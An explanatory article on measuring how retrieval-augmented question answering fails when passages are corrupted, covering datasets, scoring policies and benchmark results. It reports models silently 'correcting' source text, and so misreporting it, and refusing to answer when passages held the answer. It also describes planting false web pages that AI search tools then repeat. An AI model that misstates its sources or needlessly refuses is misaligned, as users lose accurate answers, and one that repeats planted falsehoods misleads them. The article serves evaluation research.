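# How Question Answering from Retrieved Passages Fails When the Passages Are Corrupted

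## Answering from retrieved passages, and the two meanings of hallucination

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Search engines that show a written answer above their links work this way, as do many company chatbots that answer from internal manuals. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gives two reasons for the design: a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, and models sometimes state false facts with confidence. Retrieved passages can be newer than the model, and a person can check them. But if the passages are wrong, the answer may well be wrong too, and it will read just as smoothly.

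To measure this dependence, researchers deliberately corrupt passages, which means changing them so that they are garbled, incomplete, off topic or false. They ask the system the same questions with clean passages and with corrupted ones, and compare the answers. To run such a test, they have to know where in the system the corruption enters. They also have to decide what counts as a hallucination, because the word is used in two senses, and when a passage has been falsified, the same answer is often a hallucination in one sense but not in the other.

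### From question to answer

One example question is "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The NFL is the main American football league, the AFC is one of its two conferences, and the Super Bowl is the game between the two conference champions. The correct answer is "Denver Broncos". A RAG system reaches this answer in five steps.

1. A user types the question.
2. The retriever, a search program, compares the question with every passage in the collection and gives each passage a score.
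3. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. Common values of k run from three to ten or so.
4. The software pastes these passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction. The passages as they stand in the prompt are the context.
5. The language model reads the prompt and writes an answer.

Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question, and rare words count for more. Newer ones use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and compare the vectors. In Fasolino's system each vector has 384 numbers, and the score of passage *d* for question *q* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

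$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_d\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A passage on Super Bowl 50 should score high for our question, a passage on some other Super Bowl a little lower, and a passage on photosynthesis close to zero. Fasolino's system passes the three highest-scoring passages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context, and to reply "Not enough information" if it can't. When the model declines to answer in this way, we call it an abstention.

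Some question answering systems can only copy their answers from the retrieved text. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) describes one that splits Wikipedia into more than 13 million blocks of text and retrieves the top five. A second component, the reader, then scores stretches of text within those blocks, and the system answers with the stretch that has the highest sum of retrieval score and reading score. If someone has removed every mention of the Broncos from the retrieved blocks, this system cannot output "Denver Broncos". A language model still can, because it can write words that appear nowhere in its context, which makes its errors harder to classify.

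### What the model can answer without passages

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from training alone, using only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers measure it in a closed-book condition, where the model gets the question without any passages. Super Bowl 50 took place in February 2016 and the press covered it heavily, so most current models should be able to answer "Denver Broncos" closed-book.

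Even a small model can have considerable parametric knowledge. Fasolino used questions about well-known facts and passages partly from FEVER, a dataset of claims and Wikipedia evidence, and found that 83.7% of the model's closed-book answers were correct. This knowledge can also be absent from a model's answers. When asked without context what team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers". When given retrieved passages that did not answer the question and told to use only those passages, it replied "Not enough information".

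When the context contains the clean Super Bowl paragraph and the model answers "Denver Broncos", the answer could come from the paragraph or from training, and someone reading the test results can't tell which from the wording. A falsified paragraph makes it possible to tell, because it names a different team from the one the model learned in training.

### SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions

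The Super Bowl question comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by sampling 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and extracting 23,215 paragraphs. Paid online workers then wrote as many as five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words copied from the paragraph. Spans are easier to score than free-form answers, which is one reason the dataset has lasted.

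For the development and test questions, the Stanford team collected at least two extra answers from other workers. The record of the Super Bowl question in the copy on Hugging Face, a dataset-hosting site, therefore lists "Denver Broncos" three times, all at the same position in the paragraph. The paragraph also states that the Broncos beat the Carolina Panthers 24–10 on February 7, 2016, at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. A tester who falsifies the score or the date corrupts the passage without changing the answer to the question.

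In SQuAD as published, the system receives the right paragraph, so it doesn't have to search for it, and the paragraph always contains an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that this lets a model pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the text implies it. Their SQuAD 2.0 keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these to be on topic and made sure that the paragraph contained a decoy, a wrong answer of the right type. For our paragraph, one such question would be "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 49?", with "Denver Broncos" as the decoy.

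The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried in 2018 scored 66.3 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Humans scored 89.5. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9, so a middling score on this dataset may be little better than always abstaining. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers matched the decoy exactly. The researchers checked 100 of the new questions by hand and found that 93 had no answer in the paragraph, so a system that abstained on all the new questions would probably be abstaining on some that have answers.

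SQuAD 2.0 is close to a corruption test, but its crowdworkers changed the questions, not the paragraphs, so the context is always genuine Wikipedia text. The dataset can test whether a model notices that an answer is missing, but it has no passages that give a false answer.

For Natural Questions, Google researchers took queries that people had typed into Google Search and had annotators find the answers afterwards. A typical example is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" Lee and colleagues, also at Google, made the version that RAG researchers often use. They kept only questions with short answers, dropped answers longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed the document that came with each question, so that a system has to search all of Wikipedia.

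| Dataset | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 | 10,570 | 9,533 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 130,319 (43,498 unanswerable) | 11,873 (5,945 unanswerable) | 8,862 (4,332 unanswerable) |
| Natural Questions, open version | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 |

These splits can mislead readers in two ways. The 3,610 test questions of the open version come from the original development set of Natural Questions, because Google keeps the original test set hidden. SQuAD 2.0 omits development articles that had no unanswerable questions, which cut the number of articles from 48 to 35, so a question from the older development set may be missing from the newer one.

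How people wrote the questions also matters for a corruption test. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote theirs with the paragraph on the screen. The interface disabled copying and reminded them to use their own words, but Lee and colleagues still found an artificially large overlap between questions and paragraphs. On SQuAD, plain word matching with BM25 was good enough to find the evidence. On Natural Questions and two other datasets whose questions came from people who did not know the answer, a trained retriever beat BM25 by 6 to 19 percentage points in exact-match accuracy. A RAG system will therefore tend to find the right passage more easily on SQuAD than in real use. Some SQuAD questions also make little sense without their paragraph, such as "what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide?", so they are not a fair test of either a search over all of Wikipedia or closed-book answering.

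### Two points of tampering

False text can get into the context at two points in the pipeline: after the retriever has done its work, or before.

Editing passages after retrieval does not affect the search. The retriever picks the Super Bowl paragraph as usual, and then somebody replaces "Denver Broncos" with "New England Patriots" before the software assembles the prompt. Fasolino tested this method and suggests that outside the laboratory it could happen through a compromised cache, edits to the stored documents, or a program that rewrites text before it reaches the prompt. The method gives testers control because the clean and corrupted conditions contain the same passages in the same order. Apart from random variation in the model's output, any difference in the answers therefore comes from the changed words.

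Planting happens before retrieval. Somebody adds a new document to the collection or publishes a web page for a search engine to pick up, and the document must then outrank enough others on the subject to reach the top-k. Adoption means repeating a planted false value. Suppose a planted page reaches the context for half of the questions, and the model adopts its false value in 60% of those cases. The overall adoption rate is 30%, but that figure alone doesn't show how often the retriever left the page out and how often the model received the false value but didn't repeat it. Interpreting an adoption rate therefore requires knowing how often the false value was in the context.

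A planted page usually appears alongside genuine passages, so the context contains both the false answer and the true one, such as "Patriots" in one passage and "Broncos" in another. But editing every retrieved passage can remove the true answer from the context.

Planting has worked on public search products. Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview for *Scientific American*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. During the interview Pierre-Louis searched for another of Germain's inventions, traffic officers famous for Hula-Hooping, and Google's AI Overview,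 the written answer above the search results, named two of them. When Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival hot-dog claim, the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain guessed that the BBC's article about the hoax and some blog posts had by then given the original page extra weight. The story is one reporter's account and gives no success rate, but the failed attempt is consistent with a more systematic trial that Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Four AI search tools cited the researchers' made-up concept within a week, but the researchers' attempts with most other topics failed.

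### False answers and unsupported answers

Was the hot-dog answer a hallucination? It was certainly untrue. It was also an accurate report of what the retrieved page contained.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. One type of faithfulness hallucination, which they call context inconsistency, conflicts with the provided text. In their example, the context places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

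For question answering, we can use two plainer terms. A false answer is wrong about the world, whatever the context contains. An unsupported answer is not supported by the context shown, whether or not it is true. With clean passages, false answers are usually also unsupported, and vice versa, because a good passage supports only the true answer. With a falsified passage, an answer can be false but supported, or true but unsupported. Suppose the paragraph is changed to list the New England Patriots as AFC champions instead of the Denver Broncos. A model that repeats the paragraph gives a false but supported answer, while a model that answers "Denver Broncos" from parametric knowledge gives a true but unsupported one.

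| Context | Answer | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean paragraph | Denver Broncos | yes | yes |
| Clean paragraph | New England Patriots | no | no |
| "Broncos" changed to "Patriots" | New England Patriots | no | yes |
| "Broncos" changed to "Patriots" | Denver Broncos | yes | no |
| "Broncos" changed to "Patriots" | Carolina Panthers | no | no |
| Name of the AFC champion deleted | Denver Broncos | yes | no |

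The choice of meaning can reverse a result. A model that copies every falsified passage hallucinates on every question if the tester counts false answers, but never if the tester counts unsupported ones. The reverse is true of a model that ignores the passages and always answers correctly from memory. Researchers disagree about which of these models behaves better, and a hallucination rate can't support either side unless its meaning is stated. An abstention is neither false nor unsupported because it gives no answer, so the tester has to decide whether to include it in the total.

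Older work on text generation uses a different pair of terms, which don't correspond exactly to these. Huang and colleagues describe an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that cannot be verified from the source. Both are unsupported by the source. The answer "Denver Broncos" is intrinsic if the paragraph names the Patriots instead, and extrinsic if the team's name has only been deleted. In the same survey, Huang and colleagues also define extrinsic hallucination more narrowly, as output that neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify. By that definition, the answer is not an extrinsic hallucination when the name has been deleted, because any sports almanac confirms it. Anyone comparing studies that report "extrinsic hallucinations" should check which definition each study used.

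A passage can also contain the answer string without supporting the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many districts Alabama has, to which the reference answer is "seven". One Wikipedia passage mentions the state's seven congressional districts, and another mentions that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food. Only the first supports the answer, so a program that merely searches the context for the answer string will overcount support.

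Figures from live systems should be read the same way. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study that found no support in the cited sources for one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Some of those unsupported claims may well be true. Germain's hot-dog title would have passed the same check, since the page behind it contained exactly what the answer repeated.

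## What the right answer is when the passages are false

If a model answers "New England Patriots" based on the falsified Super Bowl paragraph, whether the tester should mark the answer right or wrong depends on what the system is for. The dataset's answer key doesn't resolve this, because it was written for the clean paragraph. The tester should choose a scoring rule before running anything, since it is tempting afterward to pick the one that gives the system a better score.

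### Three policies and the case for each

Following the context makes most sense when the documents are the authority. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its manual. A chatbot that still answers "30 days" because older web pages in its training data gave that figure is worse than no chatbot. The document should also override the model's memory when the question is about a contract or an unpublished novel. Editing a document is also the quickest way to correct a deployed system, and it works only if the model follows the document. The drawback is that anyone who can falsify the document controls the answer.

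Giving the true answer makes most sense for public facts. Someone who types the Super Bowl question into a search engine wants to know who played. That person didn't choose the passages and may never open them, so accurately reporting what a falsified page says doesn't help. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, scores models by a similar standard. But a model's memory can also be wrong. Fasolino's closed-book result suggests that a system that always relied on its memory over the passages would get about one in six well-known facts wrong, even when every passage was correct.

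The third policy is to report the conflict or abstain. A model that learned "Broncos" in training and is given a passage naming the Patriots has two incompatible claims and usually no way to check either. If it silently picks one, it hides the disagreement from the user, who could look up the answer. But this policy works only when the model detects a problem, and a well-written false passage looks just like a true one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) covers 2,350 answers that three small models gave when the passage was misleading. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct.

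The policies mark the same answers differently:

| Answer to the falsified paragraph | Follow the context | Give the true answer | Report or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New England Patriots" | right | wrong | wrong |
| "Denver Broncos" | wrong | right | wrong |
| "The passage has the Patriots, but it was the Broncos" | wrong if only the passage's answer is wanted | right | right |
| "Not enough information" | wrong | no answer | acceptable |

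A policy can also change between questions in a single dataset. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the question is who holds the office today, a newer name may be correct even though the passage doesn't support it, but the older name is correct if the question is who held the office according to the document.

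### Benchmarks that reward following a false passage

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 chat models on about 4,900 questions with altered contexts. Each of the benchmark's three tasks has a different criterion for a correct answer.

- **Unanswerable** (about 2,400 questions). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote a passage so that the evidence for the answer disappeared. The correct response is "unknown".
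- **Inconsistent** (about 1,500). GPT-4o wrote a second version of the passage that supports a different answer, and the model received both versions. The correct response is "conflict".
- **Counterfactual** (about 1,000). For multiple-choice school science questions, GPT-4o wrote a long passage arguing for a wrong option, for instance that wood floats because it is magnetic. The correct response is the wrong option.

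The first two tasks draw on ten datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Crowdworkers checked the contexts for these tasks, while string matching and a second language model checked the counterfactual ones. Every prompt included the instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and the prompts for the first two tasks also specified the response to give when the answer was missing or contradictory. So FaithEval applies the first policy in its counterfactual task and the third in the other two.

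In the best-known result from the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any passage but scored only 47.5% with the false passages. The first percentage counts true answers and the second counts planted false ones, so comparing them does not establish the sharp decline that Ming and colleagues describe. A model that always gave the true answer would score 100% and then 0%. The 47.5% score shows that GPT-4o often disobeyed an explicit instruction to use only the context, even though people could extract the planted answer from the passages 95% of the time. It is not evidence that the false passages misled the model. Under the second policy, many of the other 52.5% of responses may have been successes.

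The figures below show accuracy on the other tasks for SQuAD and Natural Questions. For the unanswerable task, they also count other wordings of "unknown" as correct.

| Model | Unanswerable, SQuAD | Unanswerable, Natural Questions | Inconsistent, SQuAD | Inconsistent, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 73.2% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2% | 64.8% | 98.7% | 95.3% |
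| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.6% | 50.0% | 84.7% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 40.0% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 44.8% | 28.8% | 9.3% | 12.0% |

The strongest models of 2024 nearly always reported a contradiction between two passages when told to look for one. They were much worse at noticing that the answer was missing. Across all ten datasets, accuracy on the unanswerable task was between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower than on the original passages.

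A model's score can depend heavily on how its answers are marked. Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft model, averaged 7.4% on the unanswerable task when only the exact word "unknown" counted and 25.3% when other phrases did too. One of those phrases is the bare word "not", which can also appear in an ordinary wrong answer, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Instructing a model to report conflicts also lowers its accuracy on clean passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 86% to 78%. GPT-4o's average fell by two points. A tester who adopts the third policy should therefore use the same instruction in the clean condition.

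### When correcting the source is the error

FaithEval shows whether a model gives the planted answer, but not what it does instead. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one alternative, in which the model corrects the source's error without saying so. They call this harmful factuality hallucination, meaning that the output is true about the world but contradicts the source. In their example, a student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese misreports what the student wrote, and a teacher who relied on it would miss the mistake. Readers of legal or medical documents may also need to find the errors in them.

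To measure this, they altered names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts in two ways. The soft method turns an entity into a vector *v* with BERT, an older language model, and adds random noise *δ* of strength *α*:

$$\hat v = v + \alpha\,\delta,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The entity is replaced with the word in BERT's vocabulary whose vector is closest to the result, so "Einstein" might become "Bohr". The hard method uses a language model to generate a false substitute of the same type, with similar length and capitalization.

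Eight models then summarized the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. In the first two tasks, an output counts as harmful factuality if it contains the original entity and not the altered one. Outputs that contain both go into a separate category. This includes outputs such as "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain", which would be the best possible response under the third policy.

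The rates for summaries after soft changes look low because most altered entities did not appear in the summary in either their original or altered form. The last column below excludes those entities and is recalculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Silently corrected, of all altered entities | Silently corrected, of those that the summary mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 5.8% |
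| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the behavior worsens with model scale. This table supports that conclusion within the Llama models and between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but the highest rate is for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI markets as small. With hard replacements the trend is much flatter. By the same recalculation, the rates are 4.7% for Llama 1B, 6.5% for Llama 8B and 9.7% for GPT-4o. In open question answering with hard replacements, the trend nearly disappears. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3B and Llama 8B all stayed faithful to the altered text on 74 to 75% of questions, while the smallest model, Llama 1B, did so on only 63%. The claim that larger models correct more is therefore still a hypothesis to check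 when testing question answering.

Position in the text mattered more than size. GPT-4o silently corrected 11.8% of the softly altered entities in the first quarter of a text, but only 1.0% of those in the last quarter. This may be because Wikipedia articles put important names first. The pattern is still a concern for testers, because SQuAD and Natural Questions passages also come from Wikipedia.

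### One question, nine right answers

Both benchmarks fix a policy and grade models against it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, changed the policy and kept the question. They wrote prompts for three kinds of user. A context-exclusive user wants answers from the passages alone. A context-first user wants the passages to win where they are relevant and the model's memory to fill the gaps. A memory-first user wants the model to rely on what it is sure of and to consult the passages otherwise. Crossed with three kinds of context, this gives nine cases:

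| User need | Passage agrees with memory | Passage conflicts with memory | Passages are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | shared answer | passage's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context-first | shared answer | passage's answer | memory's answer |
| Memory-first | shared answer | memory's answer | memory's answer |

The experiments used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (a model family from Alibaba), with two public datasets and a synthetic one made for the study. No model passed more than half of the questions, where passing means answering correctly in all nine cases, and Llama 3.1 8B passed almost none. This is a strict measure, because a model that is right 90% of the time in each case, with independent errors, would pass only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of questions. Accuracy in each separate case is more informative. Forbidding the use of memory raised accuracy by up to 23 points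 when the passages differed from what the model knew, and lowered it by up to 17 points when retrieval was ideal. Most of the errors behind that drop were refusals, in which the model replied "I don't know" although the passages contained the answer.

The answer key for the memory-first row is right only when the model knows the fact and is sure of it. A model that doesn't know the fact and falls back on the false passage has followed its instructions, but is still marked wrong. Wu and colleagues screened the models' knowledge for their synthetic dataset, but they say the public datasets lack this control.

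### How the prompt fixes the policy, and when it fails to

The prompt turns a policy into an instruction the model can follow. Wu and colleagues' context-exclusive prompt requires the model to use relevant passages "even if the knowledge is INCORRECT". Without such an instruction, the model could defensibly either follow a falsehood or correct it. Fasolino's instruction to answer only from the context failed in a different way, because it led to abstention on every question.

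The wording of the prompt alone can change the results substantially. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a question and one sentence containing a false answer. The models repeated the false answer nearly 100% of the time when told to rely only on the document, and 6 to 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. With no instruction about sources, Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, but only 85.1% if it had committed to its own answer earlier in the conversation.

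Some of this behavior comes from instruction finetuning, the further training on example requests and good responses that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this training first makes models rely more on the passages a user supplies, as one would expect, and then less. They finetuned three models of about seven billion parameters and tested them along the way with passages that contradicted well-known facts. The share of Llama 2 7B's answers that followed the passage rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. Prompting the model to prioritize the passage did not prevent the drop.

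Their explanation turns on two kinds of training example. In one, the model needs the context: a question about what instrument Emmy played makes no sense without a passage about Emmy. In the other, the context repeats something the model knows already, such as that Einstein played the violin. Early in training, the model does badly on the first kind, and fixing those errors pushes it toward the context. Once it has learned them, most of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, where memory works as well as reading or better, and the push reverses. For a question on which the context's answer *c* competes with the memorized answer *a*, context reliance is

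$$M=\frac{p(c)}{p(c)+p(a)}$$

Goyal and colleagues prove that, for a simplified one-layer network, *M* rises in the first training step and falls in the second. Their experiments agree with the theory. When they removed the quarter of examples that the model could best answer without context, the drop nearly disappeared.

Finetuning on SQuAD produced the same rise and fall, although every SQuAD paragraph contains the answer to its question. A good SQuAD score is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow a passage that contradicts the answer it would give without the passage.

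Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found a loss of context awareness when they applied the chat template, the fixed format that marks the turns of a conversation. But *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with context ground their answers better and rely less on memory. So the mix of training data matters, and finetuning need not weaken context reliance. The near-total obedience that Jeripity Venkata saw in 2026 models also suggests that results from 2023-era models may not carry over to newer ones.

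### Can one model be best under all three policies?

A model can't score perfectly under both policies when the prompt doesn't say which one applies. If a model given the falsified Super Bowl paragraph answers "Patriots" with probability *p*, it scores *p* under the first policy, which counts that answer as correct, and at most 1 − *p* under the second, which counts it as wrong. A perfect score under one therefore means zero under the other. A leaderboard that uses such prompts ranks models by how well their default behavior matches the policy its author chose.

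One gap in the argument is that it assumes the answer is a single name. "The passage has the Patriots, but it was the Broncos" would satisfy the second and third policies, and even the first if the marker only searches for the planted name. But this kind of answer is no use to a program that expects one value, or to a reader who asked what happens in a novel.

It also assumes identical prompts. If the prompt states the policy, one model could in principle obey all three. In practice models fall short of this. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that both the passage and GPT-5.2's own knowledge affected its answers, whichever it was told to use. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, the model was 89.2% accurate if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% if the passage made a plausible false claim, and 71.8% if the false claim was implausible.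 When told to use only the passage, it did about 31 points worse on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its knowledge.

Attempted remedies tend to improve results under one policy and worsen them under another. Sun and colleagues found that asking for a rationale or repeating the context made models rely more on the passage, which helped when the passage was supposed to override memory and hurt when memory was supposed to override the passage. When Goyal and colleagues added training examples with false passages, models followed such passages more often in similar tasks, but in one setting accuracy on ordinary SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. A model could serve all three policies if the prompt named the one to follow, but no model in these studies did, and a gain under one policy is not evidence of a gain under the others.

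### What a model would have to know about its sources

Even a clear instruction leaves one problem that no prompt wording can solve. Suppose the model is told to give the true answer, and the passage gives the company's refund period as 14 days. The company may have changed its policy last week, or somebody may have tampered with the manual. If the prompt is the same in both cases, the model will behave the same way in both and be wrong in one of them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about training: if a supervisor observes the same thing in two different cases, the expected update to the model is the same in both, and adding retrieval does not by itself change that.

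To choose well, the model needs information that differs between the two worlds. For a planted web page, it would help to have the publisher, the date, and whether several passages are copies of one original. For the refund manual, the model also needs to be told that the operator treats it as the authority on refunds. None of this information reveals an edit made after retrieval, because the falsified paragraph keeps its genuine label. To detect such an edit, the system needs an integrity check, such as comparing a checksum of the passage with one stored when the document was approved.

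Models don't reliably use information about where a text came from or how reliable its source is. Huang describes an experiment with Astute RAG, a system that labels each piece of text as retrieved or model-generated. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompt gave a misleading source a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. Google's Gemma deferred to the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. The rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6% for a GPT model, and barely changed from about 27% for a Qwen model.

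Gemma's response isn't necessarily the best one, since a source that is right 90% of the time deserves a good deal of trust. Every source in that comparison pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored sources would have scored best. A fair test needs true passages as well. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a benchmark in which each question appears with no added context, with misleading context, with correct context and with irrelevant context, while the question and its possible answers stay fixed. A tester who adds source labels to this design and varies them independently of the text can tell whether the model is using the label or just the wording of the passage.

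## Choosing questions, comparison conditions and grades of corruption

Suppose a tester deletes the sentence that names the Broncos, and the model still answers "Denver Broncos". The model may have inferred the answer from the rest of the paragraph, or it may have been able to answer without the paragraph. Whether the tester can tell these apart depends on the choice of questions and the conditions compared with the corrupted one.

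### What SQuAD isolates and what Natural Questions adds

SQuAD supplies a paragraph with each question, so if an edit to the paragraph changes the answer, a bad search can't be the reason. The dataset also records where in the paragraph the answer starts, which lets a program find the exact words to change or protect. But each question has only one passage, so no other passage can contradict a falsified one. A SQuAD result therefore describes how a model reads one passage and is weak evidence about a whole RAG system.

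The open version of Natural Questions restores the retrieval step, which may return several passages containing the answer. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, retrieved 100 passages of 100 words each per question. On average, 16.7 of them mentioned the answer, and for about one question in nine, none did. A tester who falsifies only the top passage will often leave the true answer in a dozen others.

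Answer keys for real search queries also go out of date. For "When was the last time the Bills won their division?" the key has 1995, and the passages come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The Buffalo Bills won their division again in the 2020 season, so a model that knows this may be marked wrong even with clean passages. Other queries are ambiguous and have several valid answers. The simplest remedy is to drop these questions. *ReEval* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) did so unless the answers overlapped, like "1871" and "1871 A.D."

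SQuAD is therefore better for testing damage to the words of a passage, and Natural Questions is better for testing what happens when some of the retrieved passages are false.

### How memorised answers hide corruption

Both datasets draw on Wikipedia, which is in the training data of nearly every language model. A model may score well on corrupted passages simply because it knows the answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of corrupted reasoning steps rather than retrieved passages, calls this the question-solvability confound and gives a criterion for it. Applied to passages, the criterion is

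$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{closed-book}}\le\epsilon$$

where *ε* is a small threshold. If clean passages raise accuracy by no more than *ε* over the closed-book condition, the model could have answered most questions without them, and steady accuracy under corruption is no evidence of careful reading.

Fasolino's system easily meets this criterion, because its accuracy with clean passages was 77.6%, about six points below its closed-book result. But it always abstained when the passages were off topic, so under that prompt it was not filling gaps from memory. Meeting the criterion shows only that memory could explain a result, and another condition is needed to test whether it does.

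One such condition is the swapped answer, which Yu and colleagues tested on Natural Questions. They started with 7,189 question-passage pairs and kept those where ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of early 2023) answered correctly when given the passage. They then had ChatGPT propose a wrong answer and rewrite the passage, replacing every mention of the original answer with the wrong one. In one example, the date when Athens became the wealthiest Greek city-state changed from the late 6th century BCE to the early 4th century BCE. They counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with the rewritten passage.

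This produced 3,539 test cases. GPT-4 gave the new answer in 81.3% of them when a second language model judged whether the answers agreed, and in 54.1% when they had to match word for word. Among the questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly from the original passages, the figure was 84.7% by the second model's judgment. So for about 15% of these questions, GPT-4 did not give the new answer when the passage changed, and a test on the original passages alone would have missed this. On news questions from June 2022 onward, most of them too recent for GPT-4 to have learned the answers in training, the figure was 90.9%. This is consistent with memory causing some of the failures, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

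However, disobedience is not the only possible explanation for the 15%. The prompt described the passage as background knowledge and did not tell the model to prefer it, so a model that kept the true answer broke no instruction. Paid workers who read 500 of the rewritten passages also found that only 90.8% supported the new answer, so faulty passages could explain a good part of the remaining failures.

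Testers can also use closed-book answers to select questions. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often context overrides a correct answer, so it kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues instead kept questions that ChatGPT got wrong closed-book and right with the passage. They buried the supporting sentence in related, true material in two different ways for each question. GPT-4 answered both versions correctly for 68.4% of the questions.

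Results from these two filters are not comparable, because one keeps questions the model can answer closed-book, that is, without passages, and the other keeps questions it can't. Filtering also reduces the number of questions. Yigit-Sert began with 100 from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly closed-book, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. A comparison of the two models should use the questions that both answered correctly.

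### The conditions to compare with

Each uncorrupted condition removes one competing explanation for a wrong or a right answer.

| Condition | Context in the prompt | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The original passages | The model fails this question even with good evidence |
| Closed-book | None | The model knew the answer without the passages |
| True but irrelevant | Genuine passages on other subjects | Any context without the answer would have had the same effect |
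| Zero dose | The output of the corruption program when set to change nothing | Random variation or a software fault caused the difference |

The fooled rate is the share of questions answered correctly with clean context that the system no longer answers correctly after corruption, so its denominator comes from the clean condition. But unaltered text is not always good evidence. Yigit-Sert collected clean passages by searching Wikipedia for each question together with its correct answer and taking the three best matches. With these passages, GPT-4o got 28 of its 74 known questions wrong, and Llama got about 42% of its known questions wrong. The selection was automatic, so some passages may have been incomplete or irrelevant. A person should read at least a sample of the clean passages to confirm that they support the answers.

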